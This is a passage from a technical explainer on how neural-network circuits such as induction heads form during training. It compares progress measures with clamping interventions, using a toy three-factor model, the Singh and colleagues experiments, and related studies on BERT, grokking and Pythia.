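Measuring each part separately can reveal redundancy, but it is less useful when the parts need one another to learn. Their curves then tend to rise together, even if one part could have learned much sooner alone. Singh and colleagues show this in a toy model and then in their transformer.

### A circuit with three factors

The toy model extends a two-vector model by Jermyn and Shlegeris. Three learned vectors, $a$, $b$ and $c$, stand for three subcircuits, and training has to make their product match the product of three fixed "true" vectors, which the formula marks with a star:

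$$\mathcal{L} = \frac12\sum_{i,j,k}\big(a^*_i b^*_j c^*_k - a_i b_j c_k\big)^2.$$

Under gradient flow, an idealised form of training in infinitely small steps, $a$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = (b^*\!\cdot b)(c^*\!\cdot c)\,a^* - |b|^2|c|^2\,a.$$

The first term pulls $a$ towards its true value, but only as strongly as $b$ and $c$ already line up with theirs. The second term shrinks $a$.

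The vectors can be single numbers, each with a true value of 1. The equation then becomes

$$\frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1-abc),$$

where $1-abc$ is the remaining error. The speed at which $a$ learns is multiplied by $b$ and by $c$. If both are 0.1, $a$ learns at a hundredth of the speed it would have with the same error and both at 1.

If all three start at 0.1, they stay equal, and the time $a$ takes to reach 0.5 is

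$$\int_{0.1}^{0.5}\frac{dx}{x^2(1-x^3)} \approx 8.1.$$

It then needs only about 1.4 more units of time to reach 0.9. This is a plateau followed by a jump.

Both disappear if we clamp $b$ and $c$, that is, hold them at their true values throughout training so that only $a$ changes. The equation then reduces to $da/dt = 1-a$, and the distance from $a$ to its target shrinks exponentially, as $0.9e^{-t}$. $a$ reaches 0.5 after 0.59 units of time and 0.9 after 2.2.

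| Value of $a$ | Time when all three learn | Time with $b$ and $c$ clamped | Loss when all three learn | Loss if $b = c = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.499 | 0.405 |
| 0.2 | 5.0 | 0.12 | 0.492 | 0.320 |
| 0.5 | 8.1 | 0.59 | 0.383 | 0.125 |
| 0.7 | 8.9 | 1.10 | 0.216 | 0.045 |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 2.20 | 0.037 | 0.005 |

The length of the plateau depends almost entirely on how small the other factors are at the start. If all three start at 0.01 instead of 0.1, $a$ needs about 98 units of time to reach 0.5. With $b$ and $c$ clamped, the smaller start raises the time only from 0.59 to 0.68.

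Clamping $c$ alone gives a result in between. Each of $a$ and $b$ still grows slowly until the other has grown, and $a$ reaches 0.5 after about 1.7 units. Singh and colleagues saw the same pattern with vectors. Clamping one made learning faster but left a phase change, and learning followed a smooth exponential only when they clamped two.

They also prove that the point where all three vectors are zero is a saddle point, where the loss is flat but falls in some directions and rises in others. Moving each of three factors from 0 to a small value $\varepsilon$ lowers the loss by about $\varepsilon^3$, compared with about $\varepsilon^2$ for two factors. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, these reductions are about 0.001 and 0.01, so the initial slope is shallower when more parts interact.

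A deep linear network, which has no nonlinear functions between its layers, also computes a product of this kind, in this case of weight matrices. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) solved the training equations for such networks and found long plateaus followed by rapid transitions. Gradient flow leaves out the randomness of ordinary training, but this may matter little. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that this randomness does not fundamentally change how such networks move from one plateau to the next.

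### A progress measure for one factor

An obvious progress measure for $a$ is the loss that each checkpoint of the joint run would have if $b$ and $c$ were perfect. In the scalar case this is $\tfrac12(1-a)^2$, the last column of the table. It starts at 0.405 and has only fallen to 0.320 by time 5.0, more than halfway through. It then falls to 0.125 at time 8.1 and 0.005 at time 9.5.

This measure gives an earlier signal than the loss. By time 8.1 it has fallen by 69 per cent, while the loss of the joint run has fallen by 23 per cent. But its curve has a plateau and a jump, so a researcher could easily mistake $a$ for a part that forms abruptly. In the clamped run, the loss follows the same formula, $\tfrac12(1-a)^2$, and passes through the same values, but it falls fastest at the very beginning.

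The measures for $b$ and $c$ have exactly the same curve here, because the three factors start out equal. Unequal starts help less than one might expect. Multiplying $da/dt$ by $a$ gives $abc(1-abc)$, and multiplying $db/dt$ by $b$ gives the same expression, so

$$a^2 - b^2 = \text{constant}.$$

Suppose that $a$ starts at 0.3 and the other two factors at 0.1. When $b$ reaches 0.5, $a$ has only reached 0.57, and the run ends with $a$ near 1.03 and the others near 0.99. Since $a$ starts three times as large as the others but ends almost level with them, we can infer little from the curves about how quickly each factor could have learned alone.

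### Intervening on a checkpoint and intervening on training

Replacing $b$ and $c$ at a checkpoint is a real intervention, and it supports a causal claim about that checkpoint. At time 8.1 it shows that perfecting $b$ and $c$ would immediately lower the loss from 0.383 to 0.125. A series of such interventions nevertheless gives a curve that is only correlational as evidence about training. The reason is that $a$ carries its history with it:

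$$a(t) = a(0) + \int_0^t bc\,(1-abc)\,ds.$$

The intervention changes the values of $b$ and $c$ used to compute the loss at time $t$. It doesn't change the values inside the integral, which made $a$ learn slowly. The next checkpoint also comes from the original run, so no intervention affects what the network learns afterwards.

Clamping changes the values inside the integral. If $a$ then learns quickly, the slow growth of the other factors must have been delaying it. If $a$ still has a plateau, the cause must lie within $a$ itself or in something the clamp left free to vary.

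Restricted loss and the direct-path curve for layer 1 have the same limit. Both involve an ablation at every checkpoint, but neither ablation changes the training run, so a bend in either curve may come from any part that was learning at the same time.

The two kinds of curve measure different things, and sometimes a researcher wants the checkpoint curve. It shows how good $a$ was at time 8.1 in the original run. The clamped curve comes from a different run, in which $a$ never learned alongside poor versions of $b$ and $c$.

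### Sign and scale

Replacing the other factors with their true values also assumes that the network finds the solution we expect. The loss depends only on the product, so $(-1, -1, 1)$ is as good a solution as $(1, 1, 1)$. If $a$ and $b$ start at −0.1 and $c$ at 0.1, training ends at $(-1, -1, 1)$. The measure $\tfrac12(1-a)^2$ then rises from 0.605 to 2, even though the loss falls to zero.

Singh and colleagues avoid the sign ambiguity by trying the true values with both signs and keeping the lower loss. The scale is also ambiguous, since $(2, \tfrac12, 1)$ has the right product too. Training can reach a rescaled solution like this without an unusual starting point. If all three factors start at 0.1 but $a$ has a tenth of the learning rate of the others, the run ends with $a$ near 0.47 and the others near 1.46. The product is 1, but the measure for $a$ stays at 0.14, as though training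 had stopped halfway for $a$.

For vectors, another option is the squared cosine of the angle between $a$ and its true value, which ignores sign and length. Singh and colleagues still found a phase change with this measure, so fixing the ambiguity does not remove the effect of learning together.

Clamping avoids the ambiguity in the toy model because $a$ has to adapt to the $b$ and $c$ it receives. The problem is larger in a transformer because a head can write its information into the residual stream in many different directions, provided later heads read from the same ones. The directions it uses appear to depend on the starting weights.

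### The same comparison in a transformer

Singh and colleagues compared the two methods on two groups of steps in the induction circuit. The first group is copying, in which the layer 2 head reads a label and raises its logit. The second is every step except the previous-token head's attention, so it includes copying and most of matching.

Each progress measure was the loss at successive checkpoints of an ordinary run after a perfect attention pattern was inserted into each checkpoint. The measure for copying used the pattern of a perfect induction head, and the measure for the larger group used the pattern of a perfect previous-token head. Each clamped run had the corresponding pattern in place from the first training step.

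| Steps that remain to be learned | Progress measure | Loss in the clamped run |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Phase change, the earlier of the two | Smooth exponential |
| All except previous-token attention | Phase change | Phase change |

The progress measures correctly show that copying is learned faster than the larger group. But they show a phase change for both, so they don't reveal the difference in structure. The clamped runs indicate that some parts of the larger group can't be learned until others have been, while copying has no such dependency.

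An idealised head shows how copying could acquire a phase change from matching. Suppose that the head multiplies its attention to each label by a copying strength $g$ and adds the result to that label's logit. The right label's lead over the wrong one is then $gs$, where $s$ is induction strength. If these are the only two candidates, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-gs})$, and $g$ grows at the rate

$$\frac{dg}{dt} = \frac{s}{1+e^{gs}}.$$

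While $g$ is small, it grows about 20 times as fast with perfect attention as with an induction strength of 0.05. A similar formula, with $g$ in the numerator, describes how strongly training pushes $s$ upwards. $g$ and $s$ therefore speed up each other's growth, as in the toy model, even though the loss here is the usual one for classifiers rather than squared error. Inserting perfect attention at a checkpoint shows the current $g$, which is small because $s$ was small earlier.

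This could also explain why copying came first. Raising the logits of both labels in the sequence helps even when $s$ is zero, so copying can begin during the plateau, before matching develops. Singh and colleagues did not test this, and layer 1 may have produced some of the early increase in those logits.

The claim that copying contains no interacting parts is inferred from a smooth curve. We know the number of factors in the toy model by construction, but for the transformer the main evidence is the clamped run. Interacting parts can also produce a smooth curve if they start close to their final values. If $c$ is clamped and $a$ and $b$ both start at 0.6, the loss falls fastest at the start and has no plateau, although $a$ and $b$ still depend on each other. It is safer to conclude only that copying has no interacting parts weak enough at the start to cause a visible delay.

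### Parts that form in a fixed order

The toy model treats its three factors alike, but the parts of an induction circuit can start to learn under quite different conditions. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* studies a simplified transformer with two attention layers. Under idealised conditions, 19 numbers describe all its weights throughout training. Only three grow large, one each for previous-token attention, matching and copying to the output.

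When training could change only these three numbers, the circuit still emerged, and slightly sooner, so the other 16 did not cause the delay. The paper proves that under gradient flow from zero, the three always pass 0.5 in the same order: output, then matching, then previous-token attention.

The simplified transformer can learn, unlike a product of three factors that all start at zero, because its untrained attention averages over the whole sequence, including the right label. The output weight can reduce the loss slightly by copying this average. With $N$ item-label pairs, the right label's share of the average is proportional to $1/N$, so the output weight takes time proportional to $N$ to learn. The other two factors take time proportional to $N^2$, because matching relies on a weak trace of each item that untrained layer 1 attention leaves at its label.

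Once the output and matching weights are in place, the slope for previous-token attention is steep, so this attention forms quickly. Its curve is the last to rise, and it rises sharply, but the order of the curves doesn't show which part is hardest to learn. A part can come last because it depends on the others, and then form quickly once they are in place.

The order is not universal either, since previous-token heads formed well before induction heads in Howe's language models.

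Something outside the circuit can also delay all of its parts at once. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, studied a transformer that could either use an induction head or memorise which token usually follows which. Memorising took only one direction in the weights and came first. Once it was in place, it reduced the slope for all the parts of the induction head by a factor of roughly

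$$f_r + (1-f_r)f_v,$$

where $f_r$ is the share of queries with rare tokens, which the network cannot memorise, and $f_v$ is the share of the remaining queries whose answer differs from the memorised one. If both are 10 per cent, the factor is 0.19. Applied to the scalar model, this would stretch 8.1 units of time to about 43. The curves for $a$, $b$ and $c$ would keep their shape and all move later, and none of them would reveal the cause.

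Musat and colleagues also restricted training to four directions in the weights, three for the induction head and one for memorising, and the circuits developed much as they had in the full network. This intervention supports the view that a few interacting quantities produce the abrupt change. The proof that training stays within such directions assumes simplified embeddings and fixed value weights, and it covers only runs that start within those directions. Their experiments suggest, but do not prove, that ordinary runs move towards the same directions.

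### When several curves move before the loss

An experiment on a different task shows how an intervention can separate curves that are otherwise indistinguishable. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to read 16 numbers and add each one to its predecessor, modulo 17. Their progress measure, the share of attention that goes to the numbers needed for each sum, climbed from near 0 to near 0.8 and had clearly risen before the loss dropped.

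Two other quantities changed during the plateau. Early in training, about 80 per cent of the network's outputs were identical to the output that followed, and its internal vectors at different positions were almost parallel. Both effects weakened while attention improved and the loss barely moved. Judging from the curves alone, the repetition, the near-parallel vectors or the poor attention might have been holding the network back.

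Gopalani and Hu then changed the attention during training. Multiplying the attention to the relevant numbers by 10 from the start made the network learn sooner and reduced both other effects, while multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 prolonged the plateau. They also froze the attention weights and embeddings from a finished run and retrained the rest from random weights, which removed the plateau. The plateau remained when they instead froze the finished MLP, or the finished embeddings and output layer.

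In the symmetric toy model, clamping any one factor shortens the plateau by the same amount. That did not happen in this network, so it is clearly not symmetric. Attention was the main bottleneck, and the attention measure had been tracking it. The evidence for this is the interventions rather than the timing, since the other two quantities had also begun to change before the loss fell.

### What progress measures offer in exchange

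Progress measures need only saved checkpoints and forward passes, in which the network computes answers without updating its weights, so a researcher can apply a new measure to a training run that has already finished. But clamping requires the training data and the means to retrain the model. Singh and colleagues point out that developers of large language models often withhold the training data even when they release the weights.

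They estimate that clamping takes about three times as much compute per iteration, because it needs backward passes to compute the gradients. It could still take less compute overall, they add, if the isolated parts learn quickly enough. In the scalar model, $a$ reaches 0.9 in 2.2 units when clamped and 9.5 otherwise, so tripling the compute per unit would bring the clamped figure to 6.6. But this comparison assumes that researchers compute the progress measure at every training step. Most would compute it at a few hundred checkpoints at most, and for a model that somebody else has already trained, this is likely to take far less compute than any new training run.

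## Fixing parts of the network during training

Clamping lets researchers train one part of a circuit while the rest already works perfectly. At every training step, they run the network on some examples, overwrite chosen activations with the values an ideal circuit would produce, and compute the loss from the result. Training then adjusts only the weights that can still affect the answer. Singh and colleagues took the idea from optogenetics, in which neuroscientists use light to switch selected neurons on and off in a living brain.

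Olsson and colleagues had already intervened on the formation of induction heads by changing the architecture. Their "smeared key" modification, as Barez and colleagues describe it, builds the previous-token head's contribution into the attention computation so that the whole circuit can form within one layer. Clamping leaves the architecture unchanged and can also target other steps.

### Five steps and five clamps

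Singh and colleagues clamped parts of their image-and-label network with only head 3 active in layer 2, because this smaller network still has a phase change. They divided the induction circuit into five steps:

1. A layer 1 head attends to the previous token.
2. It copies that token's information into the residual stream at the current position.
3. The layer 2 head reads its inputs from the right directions in the stream, which they call routing. It needs the query from the last item, the keys from what the previous-token head wrote, and the values from the labels or from other layer 1 heads.
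4. The layer 2 head matches its query to the key that holds the same item.
5. It copies the value it finds there to the output.

Matching covers steps 1, 2 and 4, plus the query and key parts of step 3. Copying covers step 5 and the value part of step 3.

| Clamped from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All five steps | Phase change lasting about 200,000 iterations |
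| Step 1 | Steps 2 to 5 | Phase change with a similar shape |
| Steps 1 and 2 (layer 1) | Steps 3 to 5 | Phase change lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Matching | Copying | Smooth exponential |
| Copying | Matching | Short plateau, then a phase change lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| Layer 1 and copying | Matching within layer 2 | Closer to an exponential |

Singh and colleagues first clamped one layer 1 head so that it put all its attention on the preceding token. Researchers often track this attention pattern as a sign that an induction circuit is forming, but supplying it in perfect form barely changed the loss curve. Clamping several heads this way also made little difference. Clamping all eight slowed learning severely, probably because some layer 1 heads help layer 2 copy and could no longer do so.

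Clamping the whole of layer 1 takes two passes through the network. For the sequence A 0 B 1 A, the first pass gives layer 2 the sequence A A 0 B A. The second, third and fourth positions hold the token that came before them, as they would after a perfect previous-token head, and the last position keeps its own item for the query. The program stores the attention patterns that layer 2 computes from this input. In the second pass, layer 2 applies the stored patterns to values computed from the original sequence.

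The program clamps matching by setting head 3's attention to 1 on the correct label and 0 everywhere else. It clamps copying by using the head's raw attention scores for the two labels in the sequence as those labels' logits, and giving every other label a logit of minus one billion. If the scores are 2 for the correct label and 0 for the wrong one, the network gives the correct label a probability of $e^2/(e^2+1) = 0.88$.

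### Three subcircuits

Singh and colleagues inferred that three interacting subcircuits are mainly responsible for the phase change:

- Subcircuit A is the work of layer 1 (steps 1 and 2).
- Subcircuit B is matching within layer 2 (step 4 and the query and key parts of step 3).
- Subcircuit C is copying (step 5 and the value part of step 3).

Earlier researchers had mostly studied matching and assumed that copying was easy, so C was new. The main results held across five sets of starting weights. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* also arrived at three, by counting the numbers that grow large in a simplified transformer.

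Singh and colleagues say they believe the curves indicate the three subcircuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a later review, reports them as demonstrated, which is too strong. One clamped run isolates C and another isolates B, but none isolates A. The evidence for A is that matching plateaued while layer 1 was still learning, and its curve was smoother once layer 1 was clamped too. This is good evidence that layer 1 contributes to the delay, but layer 1 could contain several interacting parts.

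### More classes and more labels

The full network reached its phase change later when Singh and colleagues increased either the number of character classes or the number of possible labels. They used the clamped runs to find out why:

| Change to the data | Matching in layer 2 (B) | Copying (C) | B and C together |
|---|---|---|---|
| More classes | Slower | About the same | Slower |
| More labels | About the same | Much slower | Slower |

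They concluded that extra classes delay the phase change by slowing matching, and that extra labels delay it by slowing copying. This makes sense because the network has to tell more images apart in the first case and reproduce more labels in the second. They needed separate subcircuits because, as the last column shows, someone who gave the network a perfect layer 1 and studied the induction head as a whole would see the same kind of delay in both cases.

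The two slowdowns are more informative than the two results of "about the same", which follow almost entirely from how the clamps work. In the run that isolates B, layer 2 compares the last image with the two earlier images, and the program turns the scores directly into an answer. That calculation doesn't use the labels, so adding more labels could hardly slow learning. In the run that isolates C, the head always attends to the right label, whatever the images are.

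These runs also don't measure how the data affect layer 1. Both changes still slowed learning when layer 1 was clamped, so slower learning in layer 1 can't fully explain the delay, though it could add to it. In some of the repeated experiments, the ordinary network learned as quickly with 15 labels as with 10.

Singh and colleagues suggest that a large vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder, but they did not test this. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that changing the training data of a language model with 14 million parameters strengthened or weakened its induction heads, some more than others.

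### Why they clamped activations

A simpler method would be to freeze the weights of a fully trained layer 1 in a new network and train the rest. Singh and colleagues tried this with networks trained from three different sets of starting weights. They trained a new layer 2 on top of each frozen layer 1, always starting layer 2 from the first set of weights. Layer 2 learned much faster with the layer 1 from that same set than with either of the others, although all three worked well.

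The difference seems to come from routing, meaning that an untrained layer 2 has to find the directions in which the frozen layer 1 writes. It apparently starts closer to those directions when both layers come from the same network, so the learning curve partly depends on which network the frozen weights came from.

An attention pattern or a set of logits means the same thing in every network, so researchers can clamp it without choosing a donor. Relying on this shared meaning limits which steps they can clamp. To isolate subcircuit A, they would have to fix how layer 2 reads what layer 1 writes, and no single set of directions is correct for that. This is probably why none of the runs does so.

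Clamping requires three times as much computation per iteration as a progress measure, and some clamps also need extra forward passes. This hardly mattered at this scale, since an ordinary run took only about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop and the clamped runs finished sooner because they needed fewer iterations.

### How far to trust a clamped run

Clamping part of a network changes the training problem, and the network may learn a different solution. Singh and colleagues showed this by giving one layer 2 head a fixed, imperfect attention pattern and leaving the other heads free. With an induction strength of 0.4, for example, the head put 0.7 of its attention on the right label and 0.3 on the wrong one. As they lowered the strength towards 0, the smooth exponential slowed and then turned back into the usual phase change, because the network learned to use the other heads instead of the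 clamped one.

At a strength of −1, where the head attended only to the wrong label, the curve was a smooth exponential again. The network had learned to copy both labels from the context and subtract the wrong one. This "anti-induction" circuit doesn't normally emerge when there are more than two possible labels. A smooth curve can therefore come from a mechanism that the ordinary network doesn't use.

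Some clamps also make the remaining task easier. In an ordinary network, a label's position holds the sum of the label and a record of the item before it, and layer 2 has to separate them. The layer 1 clamp supplies them in separate passes. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that it strengthens their result, because a phase change remained even in the easier task. Their argument holds for steps 3 to 5. But a smooth curve is weaker evidence when the task is easier, and the run that isolates B uses this clamp. The drop from 200,000 to 75,000 iterations is also hard to interpret, because some of it may come from the separation rather than from a perfect layer 1.

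As in the toy model, interacting parts can also produce a smooth curve if they start strong enough, and copying seems to be an example. To copy a label, the network passes it through the label embedding, the head's value matrix, the head's output matrix and the final output matrix. Training has to learn all four, and the answer depends on their product. We therefore can't use a smooth curve to count the parts.

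The list of five steps also comes from the experimenters. A network might normally find repeated tokens in another way, as Olsson and colleagues suspected of GPT-2. Clamping previous-token attention would push such a network towards the textbook circuit, and the run would then show how quickly it learns the rest of a circuit it might never have used otherwise.

### Why in-context learning can fade

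In-context learning, which uses information in the current input without changing the weights, can emerge and then disappear during long training. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) used a coarser form of clamping to find out why.

They trained a similar two-layer network on 12,800 character classes, but each class had a permanent label. The context always contained another image of the same class as the final image, next to its label. The network could find the matching image and copy its label, or remember the label for that class and look for it in the context. It used the first strategy early in training and the second later. At the end, it still needed the right label to be somewhere in the context, but the label no longer had to be next to the matching image.

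Most of the change took place in layer 1, where heads that had attended to the previous token began to attend to their own position. When the researchers replaced layer 2 in every checkpoint with the layer 2 from the end of training, each checkpoint after the initial phase change behaved almost as it had with its original layer 2. When they instead replaced layer 1 in later checkpoints with the layer 1 from an earlier one, the shift between strategies stopped.

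Induction strength would have been misleading here. On sequences with swapped labels, the induction strength of the layer 2 heads first became positive and then reversed, although layer 2 itself was hardly changing. The heads' attention changed because their input from layer 1 changed.

Swapping weights between checkpoints shows where the change is, but not why in-context learning appears at all if the network will abandon it. To study that, Singh and colleagues assigned labels at random in each sequence, so that only in-context learning could work. The network got stuck on a long plateau, but it learned quickly when they fixed layer 2 and the output weights at their values from the end of the earlier run, even though that network had abandoned in-context learning. In-context learning and the strategy that replaced it evidently share a layer 2 subcircuit, and learning that subcircuit accounts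 for much of the plateau.

Because the borrowed weights might have kept traces of the earlier in-context phase, the researchers trained another network on data where only the remembered-label strategy works, and borrowed layer 2 from it. In-context learning still emerged, but only with weights taken after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences. The researchers think later weights had become too specialised. The successes are more convincing than the failures, because frozen weights can also fail when the new layer 1 doesn't write in the directions they read.

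They also predicted from their explanation that in-context learning should persist if the matching image in the context were identical to the last image. In-context learning normally has to match two different images of the same character, which puts it at a disadvantage to remembering labels, since those never vary. Using identical images removes this disadvantage, and in-context learning did then persist in both the small network and a 12-layer one. This result supports the general account, but the clamp fixed all eight heads and the output weights together, so we can attribute the effect only to the second half of the network, not to any one head or step.

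### A penalty on syntactic attention

Researchers can also discourage a mechanism by adding a term to the loss, without fixing any activation. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) did this in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* with BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations, such as that between an adjective and its noun. They began to do so abruptly, during a steep drop in the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps, and the model's grammatical ability then jumped.

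The order suggests the specialised attention made the grammatical ability possible. But across models trained from different seeds, the strength of this attention didn't correlate with the models' abilities. Chen and colleagues also point out that ablating a finished model can't show whether the attention made the ability possible, because a structure that formed early and is no longer useful may be so entangled with the rest of the network that removing it still causes damage.

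They therefore trained new models with the loss

$$L(x) = L_{\text{MLM}}(x) + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j),$$

where $L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the ordinary loss for missing words, $D(x_i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on word $x_i$, and $\gamma$ is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses syntactic attention and a negative one promotes it. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. Grammar is the share of sentence pairs in which the model preferred the acceptable sentence, so guessing would give 0.50.

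| Syntactic attention | Loss | Grammar | General language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Suppressing syntactic attention removed the sudden jump in grammatical ability, which is good evidence that the jump depends on this attention. Chen and colleagues go further and call it necessary for grammatical capabilities. The final scores don't support that claim for grammar as a whole, because the suppressed models kept much of their grammatical ability. Chen and colleagues themselves say that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some of it.

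The harm wasn't specific to grammar either. The penalty discourages a word from attending strongly to its grammatical neighbours for any purpose, so the model may have lost access to useful words. Because the suppressed model never develops the structure, the experiment can't show whether a model needs it to learn grammar or to use grammar it has already learned.

Using a penalty to suppress syntactic attention for 3,000 steps made it appear sooner and more strongly afterwards. Performance also improved slightly, but the gain was no longer significant after longer training. Longer suppression delayed syntactic attention, and still longer suppression prevented it. The suppressed models began to develop a different strategy at about step 6,000, and lifting the penalty during that transition produced the worst models. Because the penalty applies to the whole network, we can attribute these effects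 to syntactic attention but not to particular heads.

### Priors on how the network represents its inputs

Howe's *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97 with an extra loss term that encourages structure instead of suppressing it. The term rewarded similar representations for training examples in the same group. One version grouped examples by their sum, so 2 + 5 and 3 + 4 belonged together. Another grouped them by the difference between the two numbers, so 5 + 3 and 6 + 4 belonged together, and a third grouped them at random. *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (Howe, 2026) added groups based on the size of the numbers, in bands of ten, and groups that contained only a sum and its reversal, such as 2 + 5 and 5 + 2.

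| Examples grouped by | Runs that generalised within 50,000 epochs |
|---|---|
| No extra term | 10 of 10 |
| Sum | 22 of 30 |
| Difference | 14 of 15 |
| Order reversed | 15 of 15 |
| Bands of ten | 1 of 15 |
| Random assignment | 0 of 20 |

A network can use the waves it needs for modular addition to represent sums and differences, but not bands of ten. Although the bands are regular and learnable, they blocked generalisation almost as completely as random groups did. Howe concludes that a prior has to fit the features of the generalising circuit, and the comparison supports this well.

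The evidence is weaker for the first paper's larger claim, that the grokking delay is the time the network takes to form the right structure. All the ordinary runs generalised, but some runs with the correct structure added did not. At the two lower strengths, the typical run with correct groups took about 20 per cent longer than an ordinary run from the same seed. It was faster only at the highest strength.

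The extra term also increased the size of the weights. To test whether this explained its effects, Howe forced ordinary networks to follow the same history of weight norms. None of the 15 generalised, so the larger weights did not explain why the networks with correct groups succeeded. In the second paper, Howe also corrects the emphasis on speed. Ordinary training was as fast as training with the prior when the norm was held near its best value. The prior made training less sensitive to the norm. Raising the norm by 10 slowed ordinary training at least 31-fold, but slowed training with the prior by a factor of only 1.22.

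The sum prior's effect also depended on when it was applied. The typical run was 2.7 times as fast as an ordinary one when the prior was applied for only the first 2,000 epochs, 2.1 times as fast when it was applied for only the next 2,000, and 1.25 times as fast when it stayed on throughout. The prior acts on the network's final internal representation, to which the embedding, the attention heads and the MLP all contribute, so it can show which features a network needs but not which component has to learn them.

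### Fading a prior out

A network that learns with help may come to depend on it. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Training Trajectories Determine Circuit Removability in Annealable Soft-Prior Transformers*, tested this on small transformers that had to recall which value had appeared with a given key. They added a learned preference for certain distances to each attention score:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d} + g\,B_{i-j}.$$

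Here $B$ holds the preference for each distance and $g$ is a gate between 0 (off) and 1 (on). The full model also had a content-based preference, which made almost no difference on this task. When the network could set the gate itself, it answered 77 per cent of questions correctly. The table shows how well networks did without the prior after different kinds of training.

| Gate during training | Accuracy with the gate at 0 |
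|---|---|
| Set by the network | 9.5% |
| 0 throughout | 9.1% |
| 0.5 for 600 steps, then faded to 0 over 450 steps | 73.4% |
| 0.5 for 1,050 steps, then switched to 0 | 29.3% |
| Set by the network, then 2,550 further steps at 0 | 17.8% |

The network couldn't learn the task without the prior in the time available, but it could learn to work without it if the prior faded gradually. A warm start was not enough, and neither was extra training afterwards. Clamped runs carry the same risk, because a network that always receives perfect attention may learn to copy in a way that fails with its own attention. Removing the clamp at the end of training would be a simple check.

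The effect was small on a linear regression problem, where networks trained without the prior did almost as well as those trained with the fade. The result can also be attributed only to the path of training, not to a subcircuit, because the gates acted on all the heads together and different heads became important in different runs.

Yang and colleagues report that the circuit consolidated only after the gate had reached 0 at step 1,050. They measured two signs of consolidation every 300 steps. The heads' attention to the correct value first passed its threshold at step 1,500 in all three runs they traced, which fits the claim. The damage from ablating a head passed its threshold at step 1,200, but the previous measurement was at step 900, so that change could have happened before the gate reached 0, while the prior was still fading.

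## Tracking circuits in language models

Researchers can compute a restricted loss or clamp a circuit only if they know which circuit the network will end up with, and nobody knows this for most abilities of a language model. The model also learns many things at once, so its average loss can fall smoothly while individual abilities appear abruptly. Barez and colleagues warn that a loss curve without a bump is not evidence that nothing changed.

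### The bump in the loss

Induction heads are the best-known exception. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues found a bump in the training loss of language models of every size they studied, except those with only one layer. During the bump, the models formed induction heads and acquired most of their in-context learning ability.

Researchers measured a model's ability to use context as the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th. If the losses are 2.6 and 3.0, the score is −0.4, which indicates how much the model gains from the extra context. According to Barez and colleagues, the score changed abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training.

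Induction heads form at about the same time as in-context learning improves. The timing is a good marker of when the change happens, but it doesn't show that induction heads caused it, because other kinds of attention head can specialise in the same window. Olsson and colleagues tested the causal claim with their "smeared key" architecture. With this architecture, one-layer models acquired in-context learning that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models went through the transition earlier.

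Olsson and colleagues call their evidence strong and causal for small attention-only models, but correlational for larger models with MLPs. The claim that induction heads produce most in-context learning in large models was therefore a reasonable extrapolation in 2022, but they had not tested it.

### One algorithm, changing heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through much longer training runs. They used Pythia, a family of open models trained on 300 billion tokens, with 154 saved checkpoints each. They looked for the circuits behind four simple tasks in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One was completing a sentence with the right name, a task researchers had already analysed in GPT-2 small.

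At each checkpoint, they estimated for each connection how much the output would change if that connection carried its activation from a matched prompt, such as one with the names swapped. They then searched for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance. The types of head involved in the tasks emerged at similar points in training in models of different sizes. Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens in most models, and name movers between 2 and 8 billion.

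Individual heads were less stable. In the model with 160 million parameters, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Head 9 in layer 5 was the main successor head, which raises the score of the next item in a series, such as "12" after "11". It lost this behaviour towards the end of training, as head 0 in layer 11 showed more of it. The model's performance did not fall with either change.

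To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues divided the name circuit into three steps and measured each one as a share:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{effect of ablating the heads assigned to the step}}{\text{effect of ablating everything that could act at that step}}.$$

They chose the heads again at every checkpoint they tested. The share was above 70 per cent for the last step, in which some heads copy the right name and others lower the score of the wrong one. The other shares were generally above 50 per cent, and none shifted dramatically when the heads changed. The stability of the shares is more informative than their size, because they chose only heads whose ablation hurt performance, which made fairly high shares likely.

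A progress measure that tracks fixed heads would give the wrong history here. Suppose that early in training, head A contributes 4 to a step, head B contributes nothing, and other components contribute 1. Later, A contributes nothing, B contributes 4, and the other components still contribute 1. The two heads together account for 80 per cent of the step both times. But a researcher who chose B by examining the finished model would conclude that the step formed late, and one who chose A at an early checkpoint would conclude that the model had lost it.

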